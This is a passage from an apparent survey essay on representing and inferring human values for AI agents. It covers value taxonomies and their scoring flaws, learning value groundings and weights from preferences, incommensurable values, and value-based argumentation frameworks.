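Osman and d'Inverno assign every taxonomy to a person or a group, and use a separate notation for what one holder believes about another's values. They leave it to other methods to combine members' taxonomies into one for the whole community.

Graphs also have to change as values do. *Design for value change* (van de Poel, 2018) proposed a taxonomy of how values change, and Osman and d'Inverno built on this work. Van de Poel's 2024 account lists five kinds of change, and each corresponds to an edit of the graph. A new value needs a new label, as sustainability would have in the second half of the twentieth century. A new conception of an old value needs a narrower label. For example, Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a camera, felt intrusive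 to people even when it was not recording, so designers had to consider privacy of space as well as privacy of information. A new specification needs a new property. For example, a safety requirement written for steel vessels does not suit plastic ones. In the other two cases, an existing value becomes relevant to a technology or moves up or down in rank, and only its importance has to change.

### Scoring behaviour

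A program uses only the property nodes to calculate how well a community's behaviour matches its values. It multiplies the degree to which the behaviour satisfies each property by that property's importance, adds up the results and divides by the number of properties. In Osman and d'Inverno's example, p1 has an importance of 1 and p3 an importance of 0.5. Incentives to volunteer satisfy p1 to a degree of 0.5, and rules for sharing out the tasks satisfy p3 to a degree of 0.9. The alignment score is (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) / 2 = 0.95 / 2 = 0.475.

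They describe this as a weighted average, but a weighted average normally divides by the sum of the weights, which would give 0.95 / 1.5, or about 0.63. For a single community choosing between two sets of rules, both methods rank the options in the same order as long as the weights are positive. The difference matters when comparing communities. Suppose a second community behaves the same way but cares only a fifth as much about each property, with importances of 0.2 and 0.1. Dividing by the number of properties gives it 0.095, while dividing by the sum of the weights still gives about 0.63. The first score mixes how well people behave by their own standards with how strongly they hold those standards, while the second measures only how well they behave by them. Under the first method, even perfect behaviour would earn the original community only 0.75.

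Dividing by the number of properties also makes the score depend on whether properties with zero importance have been removed. The mothers' taxonomy still contains p2, which has an importance of zero. Counting it lowers the score from 0.475 to about 0.32, so the published figure assumes that p2 has been removed. Dividing by the sum of the weights avoids this problem, but importances can be negative, so the division fails if the weights add up to zero, as when a community gives one property 1 and another −1.

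Osman and d'Inverno suggest a variation in which a property counts for more if more paths lead to it from the top of the graph. In their example of equal treatment, one path runs through social justice and another through equality, so a property under equal treatment would count twice. An engineer who added a second parent to a value just to make the graph tidier would change what the agent does.

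Measuring how well a property is satisfied requires further choices. For p3, the program compares the distribution of tasks with an even one, and the property holds if the difference is below a threshold. Suppose four volunteers have done 8, 4, 4 and 4 tasks. By the Kullback–Leibler divergence, one of two measures that Osman and d'Inverno suggest, the difference from an even split is about 0.054. With a threshold of 0.1, the formula gives a satisfaction of 0.46. With a threshold of 0.05, the result is just below zero, so the same workload counts as slightly unfair. People who agreed on an even division of labour have probably never discussed which threshold to use.

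Osman and d'Inverno are also inconsistent about the scale for satisfaction. They introduce it as a number from 0 to 1, but their formulas for p1 and p3 run from −1 to 1. The difference affects the score when a community opposes something. Suppose a property has an importance of −1 and the community's behaviour avoids it completely. Avoiding it adds nothing to the score if the lowest satisfaction is 0, but earns full credit if the lowest is −1, because the two negatives multiply to 1.

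### A reversed inequality

A more serious problem is that the formula for p1 reverses the intended meaning. Osman and d'Inverno explain that, for the mothers, fairness means not asking for more help than one offers. Yet they define p1 as requests divided by offers being greater than 1, which is true of exactly those members who ask for more than they offer. The formula for the degree of satisfaction has the same problem, since a higher ratio earns a higher score. Both formulas appear in the conference paper and in the longer one, and they remain in a version of the conference paper dated February 2026. This is almost certainly a slip, because the definition's own example of a property has offers exceeding requests.

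When the ratio R is above 1, the degree of satisfaction is (R − 1) / (max R − 1), where max R is the highest ratio the engineer allows for. Otherwise it is R − 1. Suppose max R is 5. A member who has asked for help eight times and offered it twice has an R of 4 and scores 3/4 = 0.75. A member who has asked twice and offered eight times has an R of 0.25 and scores −0.75. If the app stopped members with negative scores from asking for help, it would bar the generous member but not the greedy one.

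The slip affects the worked example too. Osman and d'Inverno assume a satisfaction of 0.5 for p1. If that number came from their formula, with the same maximum of 5, the community would be making three requests for every offer. Correcting the score changes it to −0.5 and the alignment to (−0.5 + 0.45) / 2 = −0.025, so a community that looked moderately fair becomes very slightly unfair.

Nothing else in the taxonomy would reveal the mistake. The label above p1 still reads "balanced give and take", the edges are in the right places, and the importances are coherent, because coherence only compares importances with one another. The program calculates the score from the inequality as written, without using the label. Every agent that imported this graph would have the same labels, grounding and importance, and would reward the wrong people.

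Reversing the inequality also requires changing the scoring formula. Both formulas divide by zero for a member who has never offered help, which is the kind of member the mothers were worried about. Testing whether requests are no greater than offers, without dividing, would fix both the inequality and the division by zero in p1. The scoring formula would still need a rule for members with no offers.

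Even with the inequality corrected, agents that share a taxonomy can still give different scores, because the maximum ratio is part of the scoring formula and not of V = (N, E, I). A ratio of 4 scores 0.75 when the maximum is 5, but 0.25 when it is 13. To reproduce another agent's judgements, an agent would need the formula's settings as well as the graph.

### Who writes the properties, and who can check them

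Osman and d'Inverno leave the labels to stakeholders and the properties to engineers. The alignment score does not depend on the labels, so engineers write the conditions that determine which behaviour counts as fair.

The longer paper is more flexible about this. The doctors at Hospital del Mar could describe their values, how these relate and which matter most, but Osman and d'Inverno do not expect every user of an app to have the time, willingness or ability to do the same, let alone to write formal conditions. They suggest that AI could learn parts of a taxonomy from past behaviour, and that stakeholders could then approve or reject the results. That assumes people can tell a good property from a bad one, which they do not report testing. The reversed inequality gives some reason for doubt, because specialists wrote it and it has survived several versions of the work, even though it is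 about as simple as a property can be.

People would probably do better with cases than with formulas. A mother who uses uHelp can say without algebra whether someone who asked eight times and offered twice should score higher than someone who did the opposite. Van de Poel similarly recommends that designers build a prototype and test whether it realises the intended values in use. His upward question would also have helped, because it is hard to think of a value that would be served by members asking for more help than they offer.

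Engineers could store such cases in the file next to each property, with the stakeholders' answers. Another organisation could then run them before adopting the graph. But the cases would catch only mistakes that somebody had thought to test for. At the clinic, for example, test weeks in which five of the longest-waiting patients came from each district would pass both the hospital's rule and the charity's.

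Stakeholders can also agree on a property without agreeing on the value above it. Van de Poel borrows the philosopher John Rawls's idea of an overlapping consensus, in which people accept the same design requirements while partly disagreeing about the values behind them. One uHelp member might want an even workload because it is fair, and another because exhausted volunteers leave. In the graph, p3 would then have two parents, and each member's agent could use it without adopting the other's reason. This should work well until the community has to revise p3. If one volunteer has much more free time than the rest, the first member may still want everyone to do the same number of tasks, while the second would give that volunteer more.

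## Learning what each stakeholder means and ranks first

Engineers cannot fill in a value taxonomy until they know what stakeholders mean by each value and how much it matters to them. *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* (Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues, 2023) divides this work into three steps. Identification finds the values relevant to a decision, as Axies does with citizens' opinions. Estimation works out how each person ranks those values, and aggregation combines these rankings into one for the group.

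Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* that this scheme has no separate step for grounding. This is a serious gap, because a ranking alone cannot settle a dispute like the clinic's over what fairness means.

### Asking people directly

Surveys such as Schwartz's are the traditional way to estimate how people rank their values. According to *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems*, direct questions often get incomplete and hypothetical answers that do not match what people do. Rankings also change with the situation, so someone who generally puts freedom above safety may reverse the order during a pandemic. Workshops and interviews can tie the questions to one product, and some researchers bring photos or videos to help people talk about it. But each session needs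 a moderator, so few people take part.

Under IEEE 7000, a 2021 standard from the engineering association IEEE for handling ethical concerns in system design, project teams record what they learn from stakeholders in a value register. The register lists the values they have collected, the priority of each and the requirements that follow, so an auditor can trace a requirement back to the value behind it. However, the register records the values as the team understood them, so if the team misunderstood what stakeholders meant by "fairness", the register will contain the same error.

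Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, try to learn more from each person than a single word can convey. They found "The AI should be fun" among the shared values that an earlier public consultation on AI had produced, and it is hard to tell what someone who votes for that cares about. They instead define values as criteria people use in choosing that are not merely instrumental. When someone picks a restaurant to reconnect with a friend, "open tonight" is only instrumental, while "quiet enough for a close conversation" reflects something the person cherishes.

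A values card contains criteria of this kind for a particular situation. One situation in the paper is a message to a chatbot from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. In place of the label "freedom", participants' criteria include whether the reply encourages her to make her own choice without any other agenda, and whether it helps her find actions that affirm her autonomy. In place of "tradition", they include whether the reply helps her find people with more life experience, and whether it helps her see her life through the eyes of someone older. One reply could meet all four criteria, but it would be much harder for one reply to satisfy the slogans on both sides of the abortion debate.

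A chatbot interviews participants to produce the cards, then shows them pairs of cards and asks which is wiser in the given situation. The answers form a moral graph, in which each link records a situation, a card, and another card that participants consider wiser there. Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive questions. Of the participants, 89.1% felt well represented, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if their own value did not come out as the wisest. Cards from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked highest, although nobody had named them as experts beforehand.

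These results are encouraging for a process that has to be acceptable to people who disagree. But they measure only approval of the process and the graph. Klingefjord and colleagues left training a model on the graph to later work, so it is unknown whether participants would still feel represented by the model's replies. A link also gives only an order, so it would be hard to turn into trade-offs for a scheduler, for the same reason as the ranking from the doctors at Hospital del Mar.

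### Learning a grounding from comparisons

The alternative is to infer values from people's choices. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, who use the example of a driver weighing a city route against a motorway, first learn a grounding function and then each person's weights.

For the grounding, experts compare two options on one value at a time and indicate how far apart they are. If A(a) and A(b) are the scores of options a and b on that value, the comparison is a number y between 0 and 1:

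y = exp A(a) / (exp A(a) + exp A(b))

The city route scored −1.8 for efficiency and the motorway −2.1, which gives y = 0.57, a slight advantage for the city. For sustainability the scores were −2.0 and −1.2, so y = 0.31. The learner receives only the comparisons. It starts with arbitrary scores and uses the same formula to compute a prediction p for each pair. It then adjusts the scores to reduce the average of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], which is smallest when p equals y.

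The size of y matters because the judgement "the city route is more efficient" alone fits scores of −1.8 and −2.1 as well as −1 and −100. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove that if the learner fits the comparisons perfectly, and a chain of comparisons connects all the options, its scores differ from the true ones only by the same constant for every option, which doesn't change the ranking.

Few experts could express an opinion as a number like 0.57, so the paper suggests asking them to rate each option on a scale and calculating y from the ratings. Ratings of 4 and 3 out of 5 give y = 0.73, but someone using a ten-point scale might express the same opinion as 8 and 6, which gives 0.88. Using the short scale for one value and the long scale for another would distort the weights a project learned afterwards.

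### From choices to weights

Once every option has scores, the model adds them up for each person j, using that person's weights:

A_j(e) = w₁A₁(e) + w₂A₂(e) + … + wₘAₘ(e)

Here e is an option, m is the number of values, and each w is the importance of one value to that person. The learner guesses the weights, calculates how someone with those weights would behave, and compares this with the observed behaviour. If the real person takes the motorway more often than the simulated one, the learner adjusts the weights to reduce the difference and repeats the comparison. This technique, called inverse reinforcement learning, infers rewards from the behaviour they would produce.

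Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested both stages in two simulations whose true scores and weights they knew. In one, firefighters balance professionalism (following good practice) against proximity (saving lives above all else). In the other, drivers on part of Shanghai's road network balance sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The learner received 10,000 comparisons per value for the firefighters and 7,000 per value for the drivers. The team then combined the learned scores using various sets of weights. The combined scores ranked pairs of options as the true scores did in over 98% of cases for the firefighters and in every case for the drivers. The team did not test any other method for comparison.

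The learner recovered the firefighters' weights to within about 0.002. It reproduced the drivers' routes perfectly but did not always recover their weights. One simulated driver had weights of 0 for sustainability, 0.33 for comfort and 0.67 for efficiency, and the learner's estimates averaged 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. On this network, roads that save time also tend to save fuel, so a driver who cares only about time can look like one who also cares about fuel. An agent that used these weights in a city where the fast roads burn more fuel could choose routes the driver would reject.

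The conditions were also favourable because, when estimating the weights, the learner had access to each simulated agent's complete decision rule, whereas an observer of real drivers has only a sample of their trips.

### Groups of people with similar weights

Estimating separate weights for each person takes a lot of data, and a single average may represent nobody. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025) look for a middle way in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, with one grounding for the whole society and separate weights for each of a small number of groups.

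The result is judged by two measures. Representativeness is the average share of a person's choices that their group's weights predict correctly. Conciseness is the share of choices on which the two most similar groups would disagree, so it is low when two groups are nearly identical. The algorithm tries to maximise conciseness / (1 − representativeness), using a grounding that fits people's judgements about each value as well as possible. It alternates between assigning each person to the group that best predicts their choices and retraining the grounding and the groups' weights. Occasional random changes help it escape poor solutions.

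The data came from 388 train travellers in Switzerland, who each made nine choices between two routes that differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and the interval between trains. With three groups, the average results over ten runs were as follows.

| Group | Travellers | Weight on time | Weight on cost | Weight on comfort | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort first | 262 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 86.5% |
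| Time first | 88 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 79.7% |
| Cost first | 38 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.06 | 81.6% |

The groups make some sense. Business travellers made up 23% of the time-first group but 9% of the whole sample, and shoppers made up 16% of the cost-first group but 8% of the sample. The algorithm had no information about trip purpose, so these differences are a useful independent check on the groups.

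The number of groups was partly the researchers' decision. The algorithm always used as many groups as it was allowed, and two groups scored best on the team's own formula. The researchers chose three because two groups predicted only slightly more choices (81.5%) than a single set of weights for everyone (80.7%), while three predicted 84.5%.

In the supplement, a model that fixed the grounding first and then fitted one set of weights predicted only 75.0% of choices, while learning the two together raised this to 80.7%. Letting the scores adjust to the choices therefore added 5.7 percentage points, more than the 3.8 gained by going from one group to three. A plain neural network, also reported there, predicted about 96% with no groups and no constraint to follow the values' definitions. Unless the network had largely memorised the choices, much of the value model's error does not come from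 differences between people. Travellers may trade time against money in ways that a weighted sum cannot express.

The supplement also shows how scores can adjust without contradicting anybody. Suppose a traveller prefers route 1 to route 2 and route 2 to route 3. Route 1 scores 1 on comfort and 0 on cost, route 2 scores 0 and 1, and route 3 is in between on both. If route 3 scores 0.3 on each, weights of 0.6 for comfort and 0.4 for cost give the three routes totals of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, which match the traveller's order. If route 3 scores 0.3 on comfort and 0.7 on cost, no weights work, because preferring route 1 to route 2 requires comfort to weigh more than cost, and preferring route 2 to route 3 requires the reverse. Both sets of scores rank the routes the same way on comfort and on cost, so the learner can choose whichever set makes the traveller's choices easier to explain.

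The network had even more freedom in scoring comfort. The researchers counted a route as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and a shorter interval between trains. In 28% of the comparisons neither route was better on both, so nothing constrained how the network scored their comfort. With a single group, the network put nearly all the weight on comfort, which the team suspects was a result of this freedom. The large comfort-first group may have the same problem, with its "comfort" score partly reflecting other reasons people chose a train.

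In their 2026 study, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues extended the method to sequences of decisions. The program now collects new comparisons as it learns, including comparisons of behaviour generated from its current estimates. They simulated 15 firefighters, who had five sets of weights among them, and 28 drivers, who had fourteen. The drivers balanced reaching their destination against pedestrians' safety and comfort. The study compared the method with the team's 2025 algorithm and with PbMORL, an existing method that learns several objectives from preferences but does not form groups. The table shows the share of preferences predicted correctly in comparisons set aside for testing.

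| | 2025 algorithm | PbMORL | 2026 method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighters | 91.5% | 92.2% | 96.8% |
| Drivers | 77.1% | 89.0% | 90.8% |

The advantage over PbMORL is small for the drivers. The learned grounding also matched the simulated drivers' judgements of comfort in only 74.8% of comparisons, even though all the drivers meant the same thing by comfort.

### One meaning for everyone?

None of the three studies tests the assumption that people share one grounding and differ only in their weights. That assumption can fail even in a single clinic, if two groups of staff mean different things by the same value. In the simulations, the researchers gave the agents a shared grounding. In the Swiss study, travellers said which train they would take, but nobody asked them which was more comfortable. The researchers worked that out from the timetable, using the same rule for everyone. The learned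 grounding matched the results perfectly, but this shows only that a network can learn the researchers' rule.

In the earlier example, eight of the ten longest-waiting patients live in the north, and the choice that week is between the hospital's schedule (eight appointments for the north and two for the other district) and the charity's (five each). Suppose the managers care about fairness and continuity. The waiting-time score below is the share of the ten longest-waiting patients who get an appointment. The district score is 1 minus a tenth of the gap between the districts' appointment numbers, and the continuity score is the share of patients who see their usual therapist.

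| | Eight north, two south | Five each |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness as waiting time | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Fairness as equal districts | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Continuity | 0.4 | 0.7 |

Most managers understand fairness as waiting time and give it a weight of 0.8, with 0.2 for continuity. They prefer eight and two, which scores 0.88, to five each, which scores 0.70. Ben and Carla both choose five each, but for different reasons. Ben means the same by fairness as his colleagues but gives it a weight of only 0.3, so eight and two scores 0.58 and five each scores 0.70. Carla gives fairness the usual 0.8 but understands it as equal districts, so her scores are 0.40 and 0.94. A learner that assumes everyone means the same thing by fairness would estimate Carla's weight for it at below 0.5 and record her as caring little about it, even though she weights it as heavily as most managers do.

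The clinic needs a week in which both schedules let seven patients see their usual therapist, because more weeks like those already collected would not help. In such a week, Ben switches to eight and two (0.79 against 0.70), while Carla stays with five each. The clinic could also ask both managers which schedule is fairer, leaving everything else aside.

The formal model can represent such answers because it allows each person to make their own comparisons for each value. But a project would have to look at the answers person by person. If nine managers agree with the shared grounding on every pair and the tenth disagrees on every pair, the average agreement is 90%, which looks good. Grouping people by what they mean by each value, before grouping them by weights, would reveal the tenth manager. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues leave groundings that vary between agents to future work.

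### Habit, constraint and error

Even with the right grounding, a choice is evidence of someone's values only if they chose freely, knew what they were choosing and gave it some thought. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume that people choose mainly by their values and use other considerations only to break ties. This is a strong assumption about travellers. Someone who has taken the 7:40 train for ten years may never have compared it with the 7:55, yet a learning algorithm would treat every trip as new evidence of their values.

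Constraints are harder to spot because they produce sensible behaviour. In the Swiss data, the cost-first group had incomes about 9% below average and less access to a car. Its members may care about comfort as much as anyone but be unable to pay for it. The business travellers who put time first may not have been paying for their own tickets. If a planning agent treated these weights as values, it would offer poorer travellers slower trains as if that were what they wanted.

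Errors also make it hard to infer values from choices. A passenger who takes the slower train may like the route or may have misread the timetable. *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* reports the criticism that inverse reinforcement learning cannot estimate a person's values and their rationality at the same time, since either unusual values or faulty reasoning can always explain a strange choice. It recommends looking at people's justifications as well as their actions. In one such method, Siebert and colleagues used choices and written motivations from a green energy survey, and gave priority to the values that people mentioned in their motivations.

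A one-sentence reason from a stakeholder can resolve an ambiguity that many choices leave open. If Carla writes that the south has been underserved all year, the clinic should check what she means by fairness before changing her weights. If Ben writes that patients recover faster with a therapist they know, his low weight for fairness is probably right. A traveller might write that the faster train was too expensive, which suggests a constraint.

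People also give reasons that sound better than the real ones, and *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* warns that some may deliberately mislead the system. It proposes going back to the person whenever an estimate looks odd. In its example, a software agent finds that the values it has inferred for a citizen, Amber, differ from those of her society. The list may lack a value she holds, the agent may have misread her behaviour, or she may not accept that she differs from everyone else. The agent asks her about specific actions, such as why she voted for a certain proposal. Her answer can then be tested on new choices. If Carla says she wants equal districts but picks eight and two in the week when continuity is the same, the clinic should ask her again.

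## Values that conflict or cannot be put on one scale

A program can learn exactly what one person means by each value and still be unable to choose an action, because that person's values may require different actions. In an example from Tzeng and Dignum, an employee who values honesty and transparency is ordered to withhold information from a client until negotiations are over. A learning method that estimates weights would give one weight to transparency and another to the company's interests. Weighting them this way assumes that a gain in one value can make up for a loss in the other, which is true of some conflicts but not all.

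### Trade-offs, missing units and refusals

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin called values "incommensurable" when people cannot fully realise them together. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, illustrates Berlin's idea with justice and mercy: justice might require punishing a criminal, while mercy might favour forgiving them. Berlin concluded that a political ideology built around one fundamental value is bound to sacrifice others. But people can often compare values that conflict in this sense. For example, a clinic manager may make the ordinary trade-off of giving up one patient's usual therapist so that four others can start treatment, and have no doubt that it is worth it.

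Chang calls values "incommensurable" only when they have no common unit of measurement, so nobody can say, for instance, that fairness is worth 20 units more than pleasure. A ranking may still be possible, since the manager can be sure that one schedule is better without knowing by how much. Two options are incomparable when they cannot even be ranked. Chang adds that options are always compared in some particular respect, so two careers may be incomparable for a person's well-being while one clearly offers more financial security. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* and Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, instead call two options incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good. Here the word has Chang's meaning.

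Some people refuse to trade a value at all. The philosopher Joseph Raz imagined someone who is indignant at being offered a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. In Raz's view, only people who regard companionship and money as incomparable are capable of companionship. He denied that companionship is simply worth more, because then anyone who chose the money would be acting against reason. Chang replies that incomparability works the same way in both directions, whereas people would not sell a friendship for money, at least up to some amount, but would gladly buy one if they could. This suggests that they rank friendship far above money. A program can act on a refusal to sell, but knowing only that two values are incomparable gives it no way to choose between them.

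### The small-improvement argument

The best-known argument that some options defy ranking starts from a choice of career. Raz compared a lawyer with a clarinettist, and Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, compares a corporate lawyer with a philosopher. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The legal career is neither better nor worse than the philosophical one.
2. The legal career with an extra $1,000 is better than the original legal career.
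3. The legal career with an extra $1,000 is not better than the philosophical one.
4. Therefore the two original careers are not equally good either.

The conclusion follows because anything better than one of two equally good options must also be better than the other. If options can only be better, worse or equally good, the two careers are incomparable.

The clinic could use the same test on a manager who cannot choose between two schedules. If she thinks they are equally good, she should prefer either one once it is changed to let one more patient see their usual therapist. If she still cannot choose, a program that gave the original two schedules the same score would misrepresent her judgment.

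One objection is that the manager may simply not know which schedule is better. Chang answers with a choice between coffee and tea. A person who has tasted both knows everything relevant to which tastes better to them, and may still not find that a slightly more fragrant tea tastes better than the coffee. Sceptics can accept this for tastes but resist it for careers, where people don't have the same authority over which option is better. So Chang also describes an appointments committee that studies two philosophers' writings in depth and concludes that neither shows more talent. She argues that the committee has positive evidence for its conclusion, and that anyone who thinks one candidate must be better, or the two exactly equal, has to explain why careful judges make this mistake so regularly.

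Vagueness is a harder problem for the argument. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs does not help, because "bald" has no sharp boundary. "Better than" may be vague in the same way. If so, it is neither true nor false that the improved legal career is better than the philosophical one, and the third premise fails. Gustafsson (2013) rejects the argument on such grounds, and Chang concedes that the argument alone does not rule out vagueness. Broome, in *Incommensurateness is vagueness*, goes further and claims that these cases are just vagueness, although he calls neither of his two arguments conclusive. An earlier argument of his relied on a principle about comparisons that *Broome's argument against value incomparability* (2004) found dubious. Elson (2017), in *Incommensurability as vagueness*, defends the same view without that principle.

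Chang thinks that many hard cases are neither vague nor incomparable. She proposes a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, in which two options are "on a par". In her example, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative than the other, and they are not equally creative. She then imagines a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo and ends with a very bad one, each slightly worse than the last in a single respect. Mozart is clearly more creative than the bad sculptor, so those two are comparable. Chang argues that one such small difference cannot make a comparable pair incomparable, so Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo. She acknowledges that this reasoning resembles the fallacy that losing one hair never makes anyone bald, but argues that her case is different.

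Developers can build an agent without settling this debate. Whether the manager's schedules are incomparable, on a par or vaguely related, recording them as tied is wrong, because it implies that the slightest improvement to either schedule would make it the better one.

### A compromise that no weights can select

Suppose the clinic can choose between three schedules and scores each from 0 to 1 on two values. The first schedule scores 1 for fairness and 0 for continuity, the second scores 0 and 1, and a compromise scores 0.45 on both. If fairness has weight w and continuity has weight 1 − w, the totals are:

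- fairness-only schedule: w
- continuity-only schedule: 1 − w
- compromise: 0.45w + 0.45(1 − w) = 0.45

The weights w and 1 − w add up to 1, so the larger is always at least 0.5. One of the extreme schedules therefore beats the compromise for any non-negative weights. A rule that requires at least 0.4 on each value selects the compromise, because the other two schedules fail it.

| Rule | Schedule it selects |
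|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Fairness-only or continuity-only, depending on the weights |
| Partial order that compares the schedules value by value | None: all three remain |
| Strict priority for fairness | Fairness-only |
| Minimum of 0.4 on each value | Compromise |

Two agents could thus share labels, grounding and equal weights but still choose different schedules, because one adds up the scores and the other also requires a minimum score on each value. To predict each other's choices, they would need to exchange their rules for combining values as well as their weights.

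The trouble comes from adding the raw scores. If the program first takes the square root of each score, so that the first gains in a value count for more than later ones, the compromise gets 0.67 with equal weights and the other schedules get 0.5. A different formula can therefore reward balance. But no formula that gives each option a single number can represent two options as incomparable, because it always ranks one above the other or makes them equal.

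### Partial orders, strict priority and minimums

A partial order ranks some pairs of options and leaves others unranked. The simplest kind ranks one option above another only if the first is at least as good on every value and better on at least one. Options that no other option beats in this way are called Pareto optimal. Wang objects that this rule leaves too much unranked. In a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, both options would be Pareto optimal because each is better on one value, although nobody finds that choice hard. The rule also doesn't distinguish options that a person considers equally good from options the person cannot compare.

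A range of weights can do better. Suppose the manager says only that fairness should weigh between 0.4 and 0.6, with the rest going to continuity. The program then ranks one schedule above another only if the first schedule's total is higher at every weight in the range.

| Schedule | Fairness | Continuity | Total if fairness has weight 0.4 | Total if fairness has weight 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
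| A | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| A, slightly improved | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.56 |

The improved version of A beats A throughout the range, but neither version beats B or loses to it throughout. This is the pattern in the small-improvement argument, and no single score can reproduce it. But the range does not explain why the manager leaves the pair unranked. Chang objects that partial orders have no separate place for options on a par.

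When agents choose under risk, partial orders can also give conflicting results, depending on how the program compares plans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a puzzle by Caspar Hare in which a coin toss decides the outcome of two plans. The first plan leads to an improved A on heads and an improved B on tails, while the second leads to B on heads and A on tails. If the program compares the plans separately for heads and for tails, it can't rank them, because an improved A does not beat B and an improved B does not beat A. If it compares their average totals, the first plan wins at every weight in the range. Philosophers still disagree about whether there is a reason to prefer the first plan, so developers who use partial orders have to decide for themselves.

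Under strict priority, the program uses the second value only to break ties on the first. This suits someone who will not give up any amount of one value for another. But with fairness first, the program would choose a schedule that scores 0.51 for fairness and 0 for continuity over one that scores 0.50 and 1. If measurements are so fine that ties almost never occur, the second value has almost no influence. A weighted sum can reproduce strict priority only if the scores move in fixed steps. With steps of 0.1, for example, it is enough to give the first value more than ten times the weight of the second.

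Few people give even their highest values strict priority over all others. Chang gives the example of an emergency-room doctor who could save more lives by working 20 hours a day but works 16 and sometimes has a good meal. Chang argues that the doctor has not misjudged the value of life, because a life well lived calls for a balance. A program that gave saving lives strict priority would recommend the 20-hour day.

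Minimum thresholds give a value priority up to a point. They can represent moderate duty-based ethics, which forbids lying for ordinary benefits but allows it to prevent a nuclear war. Their weakness is the sharp cut-off, since a minimum of 0.4 on each value rejects a schedule with scores of 0.39 and 1 but accepts one with 0.4 on both. The rule also needs a fallback for weeks when no schedule passes and a way to choose when several do.

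### Value-based argumentation

Conflicts between values can also be represented as arguments that attack each other. *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* (Bench-Capon, 2003) extends an existing model in which arguments are nodes in a graph and edges show which argument attacks which. It assigns each argument one value from a set and gives each audience its own ranking of those values. An attack succeeds unless the audience ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacker's. For example, two people may agree that higher taxes promote equality, that lower taxes promote enterprise, and that equality and enterprise are both good. Whether the argument for higher or lower taxes wins then depends on which value the audience ranks higher.

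In Bench-Capon's main example, Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin through no fault of his own. To save his life, he enters the empty house of another diabetic and takes some of her insulin.

| Argument | Value | What it attacks | If life ranks first | If property ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Hal may take the insulin to save his life | Life | Nothing | Accepted | Accepted |
| B: Taking it infringes the owner's rights | Property | A | Accepted | Rejected |
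| C: If Hal compensates her, her rights are intact | Property | B | Rejected | Accepted |
| D: Nobody should die for being poor, so Hal need not pay | Life | C | Accepted | Accepted |

If life ranks first, D defeats C and B stands, but B's attack on A fails because life outranks property. If property ranks first, C survives D's attack and defeats B. Hal may therefore take the insulin under either ranking, and the results differ only on compensation. An agent that does not know how its user ranks life and property could still act on A and ask about the payment.

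The life-first result also shows that Hal infringed the owner's rights even though he was justified, whereas a weighted sum would show only that taking the insulin scored higher. Chang notes that a gain in one value sometimes does not make up for a loss in another, so people can reasonably regret what they gave up even when they chose the better option.

The model can also include facts, which Bench-Capon ranks above every value. Someone might argue that Hal endangers the owner's life. Ranking life first does not protect Hal from this objection, because that argument also rests on life, but the fact that she has plenty of insulin does.

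The model's main limitation is that it doesn't represent how much of a value is at stake. If life outranks property, an argument about a tiny risk to life defeats one about the loss of someone's entire property, much as under strict priority. The original version also allows only one value per argument, but *Preference-based argumentation* (Kaci and van der Torre, 2007) extended it to arguments that promote several. Testing whether every possible audience would accept an argument can also be slow, because in the worst case the program has to try every ranking of the values, and Schwartz's ten values have 3,628,800 rankings. Bench-Capon, however, expects most disputes to involve only a few values.

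### The case for numbers, and when to ask a person

An agent has to act even when the people it acts for cannot rank the options. Wang describes how a self-driving car chooses a path at every time step by minimising a single cost function, a weighted sum of terms for safety, comfort, progress and other objectives. Engineers tune the weights to make the car drive reliably, and according to Wang nobody claims they represent a defensible ethical judgement about risk. But any car on the road distributes risk somehow, and people can at least inspect and criticise explicit weights. Even Aristotle, who denied that money could measure all values, suggested that a conventional unit might be good enough for practical purposes.

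Economists add that choices imply trade-offs anyway. If a shopper buys 3 apples and 4 oranges when she could have afforded 5 apples and 2 oranges, they say she prefers the first bundle. As long as her preferences are consistent and cover every pair of bundles, they can represent them with numbers. Wang points out that this approach assumes any two bundles can be compared. A shopper who could not compare the bundles would still have to choose one, and a program that inferred weights from her purchase would treat an arbitrary choice as a considered trade-off.

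Agents without a complete ranking may also waste resources. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who chooses a musical career over a legal one, then switches to a slightly worse legal career, then to a slightly worse musical one. She can't compare the options at each step, so each choice seems permissible. She then pays to return to her original musical career. Broome replies that choosing music over law also means choosing it over any worse legal career, so she should refuse the first switch unless she repudiates her earlier choice. A program could follow this advice by recording the options it has turned down and refusing anything worse than those.

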